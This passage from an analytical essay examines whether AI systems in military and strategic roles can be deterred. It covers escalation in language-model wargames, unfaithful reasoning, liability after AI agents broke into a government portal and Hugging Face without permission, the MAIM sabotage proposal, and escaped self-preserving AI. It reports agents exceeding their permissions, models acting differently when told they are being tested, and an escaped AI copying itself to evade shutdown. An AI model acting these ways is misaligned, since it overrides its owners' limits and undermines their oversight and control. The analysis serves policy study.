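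Some of the escalation may come from the design of the games. In the 2024 simulation, a language model also described the consequences of each day's moves, so an alarming description could have prompted the next escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, lists this among five ways such wargames can go wrong, and argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe.

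A model's instructions and settings also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 simulation with one small model. Asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. The result is less reassuring for a rival, because an owner who can reduce escalation by adding 50 words could presumably remove them just as easily.

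### Do models respond to punishment?

Most of these simulations show how far models escalate rather than how much a threat changes their behavior. Experiments that vary one feature at a time come closer to measuring deterrence.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The models received forecasts with a low or high value for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. Its average effect was about 1.4 times that of civilian victims and nearly four times that of economic cost. This fits the traditional view that denial deters better than punishment. But the forecasts did not define how high "high" was, and they described the expected costs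 of a war, not an enemy's threat. Telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut their average rating from 20.7 to 7.3.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) studied a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, so punishment was impossible. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was already winning. The same model reached 450 in only one of Payne's six open-ended games, where the rival could strike back. This difference doesn't establish that the threat of retaliation deterred the model, because the games had different rules and Touchent stressed in the prompt that the country's leaders expected to win. A proper test would run the same crisis with and without the possibility of retaliation.

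Two other experiments suggest that models do not weigh punishment as deterrence theory assumes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens to a group. People contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round when they could punish one another. Model agents of every size contributed slightly less when punishment was allowed. Agents punished in one round also did not tend to punish others more in the next.

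*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests some models seemed never to give in to threats, but even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. A model that does the latter responds to threatening language whether or not it has anything to lose. A bluffer could exploit such a model, but a deterrer would gain little by making its threat more credible or its assurance more reliable.

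### Different answers to the same crisis

A model that responds to threats may not respond consistently. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let five models answer in their own words and found that the recommendations differed in substance, not just in phrasing. The answers were more consistent when the models had to respond to a specific incident. This is more encouraging for deterrence, which depends on the response to a particular act.

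Jensen and colleagues measured consistency on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers were the same only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

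This is less erratic than it sounds, because a model that chose its most frequent option 85 per cent of the time would give five identical answers in only about 44 per cent of cases. In the deterrence game, a policy that retaliated after 85 per cent of attacks and struck 15 per cent of restrained targets would have a gap of 0.7 between p1 and p0. That gap would deter an opportunist in a single crisis, but not over a long run of harmless incidents. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, so consistency does not guarantee safety.

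It chose a nuclear strike in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, while 95 per cent of Payne's games included an action scoring 450 or more. Part of the difference is that each of Payne's games involved many decisions, about 31 on average across the two sides. With a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike at each decision, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Payne's category of actions scoring 450 or more also included threats against cities, even if nobody fired a weapon. The rest may come from the rules, the prompts or the pressure of a continuing conflict.

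A model's answer can also depend on which countries are involved. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In an informal blog test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same family, did not show this pattern. Tests that used fictional countries or a closely related model could therefore badly mislead a rival.

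Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time when it was already winning. Telling it to write its analysis in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, raised the rate to 93 per cent. When told to write the analysis in Japanese, it launched 37 per cent of the time.

Knowing how people behave does not help much in predicting the models either. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students who had played four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

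### Can a rival trust the written reasons?

The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which would be valuable intelligence if it explained their actions. Payne argues that it partly explains them, because each model had to write its assessment before choosing an action, and the assessment then became part of its input. But writing the assessment first does not show that the reasoning caused the choice, since the same underlying tendency could have produced both. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but kept to the restraint that was causing it to lose.

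A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. When Fish and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of pricing agents, the agents changed their prices. Touchent's instruction to reason in Japanese is a similar test, although it may have affected the model in other ways. In the English version of Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cautions that this does not show which caused the other.

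The models' explanations can also sound more peaceful than their actions. In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, all six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but their explanations mostly emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A rival that relied on those explanations would set p0 too low and could be caught unprepared.

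## Can the people who deploy the policy be deterred instead?

A rival that cannot predict a policy can instead threaten the people in charge of it. They decide whether to deploy the policy, which weapons to give it and when to withdraw it, and they have cities, budgets and careers to lose. Promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control rely partly on this, because threats can influence the people who control the weapons.

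Opacity matters less to this kind of threat. An owner doesn't have to know why a policy attacks to see that deploying it is dangerous, just as a dog's owner can buy a muzzle without knowing why the dog bites. But the threat works only under three conditions:

1. The owner can restrain the policy in time.
2. The owner expects the rival to hold it responsible for what the policy does.
3. The owner does not profit from calling an attack an accident.

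### Restraining the policy in time

In 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australia's medicine spending broke into a government statistics portal without being told to. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days later. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which would make the delay 24 days. Either way, OpenAI could not have stopped an intrusion it did not know about, so a threat could only have changed what the company did beforehand, such as how closely it watched its agents.

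Owners have more time when a policy only gives advice. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Citing CNN, Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. People still had to order the interception, so China's power to retaliate could restrain them.

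That chance shrinks as machines replace officers. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) warns that one hack or one misaligned system could make much of a force act against its owner's wishes, because no subordinates would be left to question a strange order. Torges recommends authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one part can reach, and requiring more than one party to approve major actions. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control, but often resist the third, which constrains them. A rival's threat gives them another reason to adopt all three.

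### Who answers for an accident?

After an accident, AI companies have more reason to expect anger than a penalty. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. After OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's head called for a way to hold companies accountable but said he would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that legal liability could restrain such agents if the law changed. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the largest gaps in the liability of the companies that develop the models.

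The law on states is clearer in one respect, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with the help of AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). It is less clear when a mistake excuses the state. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that mistakenly believing it was under attack might relieve it of legal responsibility. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) notes that states often make such arguments, and that opaque AI can make it impossible to establish what anyone intended. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem raises the case of a defensive system that violates another state's sovereignty without the people who deployed it knowing.

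Deterrence depends on what the owner expects the rival to do, whatever a court might decide years later. An owner that expects to be excused for accidents can order an attack and blame the policy. It can also deploy a policy it suspects is aggressive and avoid finding out whether it is.

### How punishment changes the owner's care

Suppose a policy saves its owner 8 a year compared with ordinary forces, but may launch one attack a year that the owner did not order. As in the running example, the owner gains 10 from an attack and loses 100 if punished. The owner can reduce the risk of an unordered attack by testing the policy, monitoring it and limiting its weapons, but cannot eliminate it.

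| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of attack | Owner's payoff if no accidents are punished | If half are punished | If all are punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Basic | 1 | 5% | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| High | 4 | 1% | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The owner does best by taking no care if the rival excuses accidents, basic care if it punishes half of them, and high care if it punishes all of them. If no safeguards existed and the chance of an attack stayed at 20 per cent, an owner facing certain punishment would withdraw the policy, because deploying it would yield −10 and withdrawing it would yield 0.

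A rival that punishes every accidental attack will sometimes punish an owner that took every available precaution. Each time the rival punishes, it loses 20 instead of the 5 it would lose by not responding. But attacks fall from one every five years to one a century, so the rival's average loss falls from 1 to 0.2 a year.

The rival could instead excuse any owner that took high care. Some international lawyers favour a similar rule for states, under which an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. The owner would still choose high care, because it would get 4.1 with high care and 2.5 with basic care. But the rival would have to judge the owner's care largely from records that the owner controls. The owner would do better to take basic care and save the money if it then had more than a 32 per cent chance of passing as careful. A rival that cannot reliably investigate how much care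 the owner took may have to punish true accidents as well.

The penalty can be milder than war. If the rival always responds to accidents, any penalty above about 17 makes basic care better than none, which cuts the chance of an attack from 20 to 5 per cent. Compensation or sanctions might be enough to achieve this. High care becomes worthwhile only when the penalty is above 85. The threat of the smaller penalty is also easier to believe, because the rival risks less by imposing it.

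Punishing the owner makes less sense if somebody else caused the attack, because an owner that expects punishment for other people's attacks has less reason to show restraint. A third country might hack the policy to start a war between the owner and the rival. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that AI could produce hard-to-trace weapons and false evidence about who used them.

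### Making the attack fail

Denial works on attackers that no threat can influence. A good defence stops a policy's attack whether or not anyone understands the policy. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the breached portal's security to a fence that was not particularly high. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, which it could do without knowing why the agent had broken in.

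Denial can also deter attackers that respond to results. If an attacker gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 2 from a failed one, attacking stops being worthwhile once the defence blocks more than five attacks in six. A policy that doesn't respond to losses will keep attacking, but the defence will still block the same share.

The defender needs to know something about the possible attacks, and an opaque policy may find one that nobody expected. It may also make many attempts, and a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of them has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. That risk might be acceptable for a statistics website, but not for a city under nuclear attack. A very good defence can also alarm a rival, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack.

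### Threatening a rival's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterring governments from building the most dangerous AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to use superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to dominate the world would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start covertly, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres.

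The target is a human government, so ordinary deterrence theory applies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, tested the proposal against seven conditions in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025):

1. A state cannot do the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can tell when a state crosses it.
3. The deterrer can explain clearly where it is.
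4. The deterrer has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer has the will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs the possible gain.
7. The state being threatened responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI's main objection is to the red line, which Hendrycks suggested drawing at fully automated AI research. MIRI argues that this would leave very little time to respond. Progress towards automation is also gradual, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. A state could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but until it had them it would not know when sabotage was justified.

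MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's analyst had seen, which the analyst calls a limited sample, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them.

Suppose a state values finishing a project at 60 and loses 5 by attempting it. If sabotage would only make the project fail, the state is better off trying unless sabotage has at least about a 92 per cent chance of success. A state that gives up loses the project too, so sabotage would leave it only slightly worse off than giving up. MIRI concludes that states using MAIM would probably have to threaten things other than AI projects, which risks a wider war. MIRI prefers earlier red lines on advanced chip manufacturing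 and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that red lines can work without being precise. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke nuclear retaliation. They add that, under most projections, states would have months or years to respond to automated research. Even a state that continued its project would have to spend heavily on protecting it, which would slow the project down.

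A vague red line can deter, but the power grid is weak evidence of this, because a rival that never wanted to attack the grid would also have left it alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, including those Wildeford makes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that MAIM stops a project before it is finished, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage can work as denial, but it offers little assurance, because a state that doesn't know who is attacking its project, or why, cannot tell whether stopping would end the attacks.

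The timing is crucial because retaliation might be impossible afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build human-level AI. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. If I is 5 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed about 17 when π is 0.9, but 950 when π is 0.1. In the AI race, the paper assumes that a winner in control of its AI would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not retaliate and waiting would no longer be safe. This is a strong assumption, but if it is right, sabotage has to work before the project is finished.

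*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterring the people who deploy a policy requires each side to see and reach the other's projects. If states protected their projects well enough, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. The arrangement might also be temporary. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) links the cost of deterring violations of an AI agreement to the time available to respond, which may shrink as computing power grows.

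### Demonstrating restraint

A state that stops building powerful AI also needs some assurance that its rival will not build it and use it against the state that stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja think no such promise would be believable. They argue that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could earn some of that trust. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival, which would give them less reason to start a war to prevent that advantage. They identify two main obstacles. Powerful AI could give a government far more to gain from breaking its promises, and the government's intentions could change once it had that power.

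Spending money to show good intentions would achieve little. A peaceful state and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one might pay more because it would gain the chance to dominate everyone. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate others could work better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. If the United States stood to gain 50 from domination, the threat of losing chips worth 60 would be enough to restrain it, but not if powerful AI raised the gain to 500.

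More ambitiously, the United States could make its own aggression impossible by building AI that refuses to help with it, or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Adversaries would then have to verify the systems they knew about and confirm there were no secret ones. The AI might also have already helped invent weapons that work without it.

Assurances don't have to be perfect, because an adversary may doubt that the danger will ever arise. Suppose the adversary would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of American domination. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold off only if it sees at most a 10 per cent chance that the United States would misuse that advantage. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first,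 it will tolerate up to a 67 per cent chance of misuse.

Patell and Guest therefore see some value in modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, or giving Congress more oversight of first strikes. They expect each step to be weak alone, and they consider the chip escrow and purely defensive weapons speculative. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, even modest assurances could help, because neither side would be giving up an outcome it preferred.

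### An AI with no owner

None of this helps against an AI that has escaped everyone's control. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence may make no sense against a powerful rogue AI, which could copy itself, secure its own computing power and energy, and ignore sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even force. It might also be unable or unwilling to respond to threats as a government would.

The argument shows only that familiar penalties might fail. Generous and colleagues describe an AI that tries to preserve itself. Such an AI could respond to the risk of losing its computing power even if it had no owner. Some learned policies also become less aggressive after punishment, even though they have no model of their opponent.

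Copying makes an AI harder to punish, though. If the AI loses only 5 when one network is shut down, because most of its copies survive, an attack that gains it 10 is worthwhile even when punishment is certain.

Assurance may be an even greater problem. People would probably try to shut down an escaped AI even if it attacked no one, so it would have little to gain by not attacking. A government could promise to leave a peaceful AI alone, but the AI would have little reason to believe the promise, and the government might be reckless to keep it.

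Generous and colleagues think such an AI may be unlikely in the near term. The agents that broke into computer systems in 2026 acted without permission, but they had owners. Even an AI that escaped would have had an owner beforehand, and the threat of punishment could make that owner more careful. But an owner can lose only what it has, so a company worth 50 has no more to fear from a penalty of 5,000 than from one of 50. And if the escaped AI destroyed the courts or the government, nobody would be left to impose any penalty.
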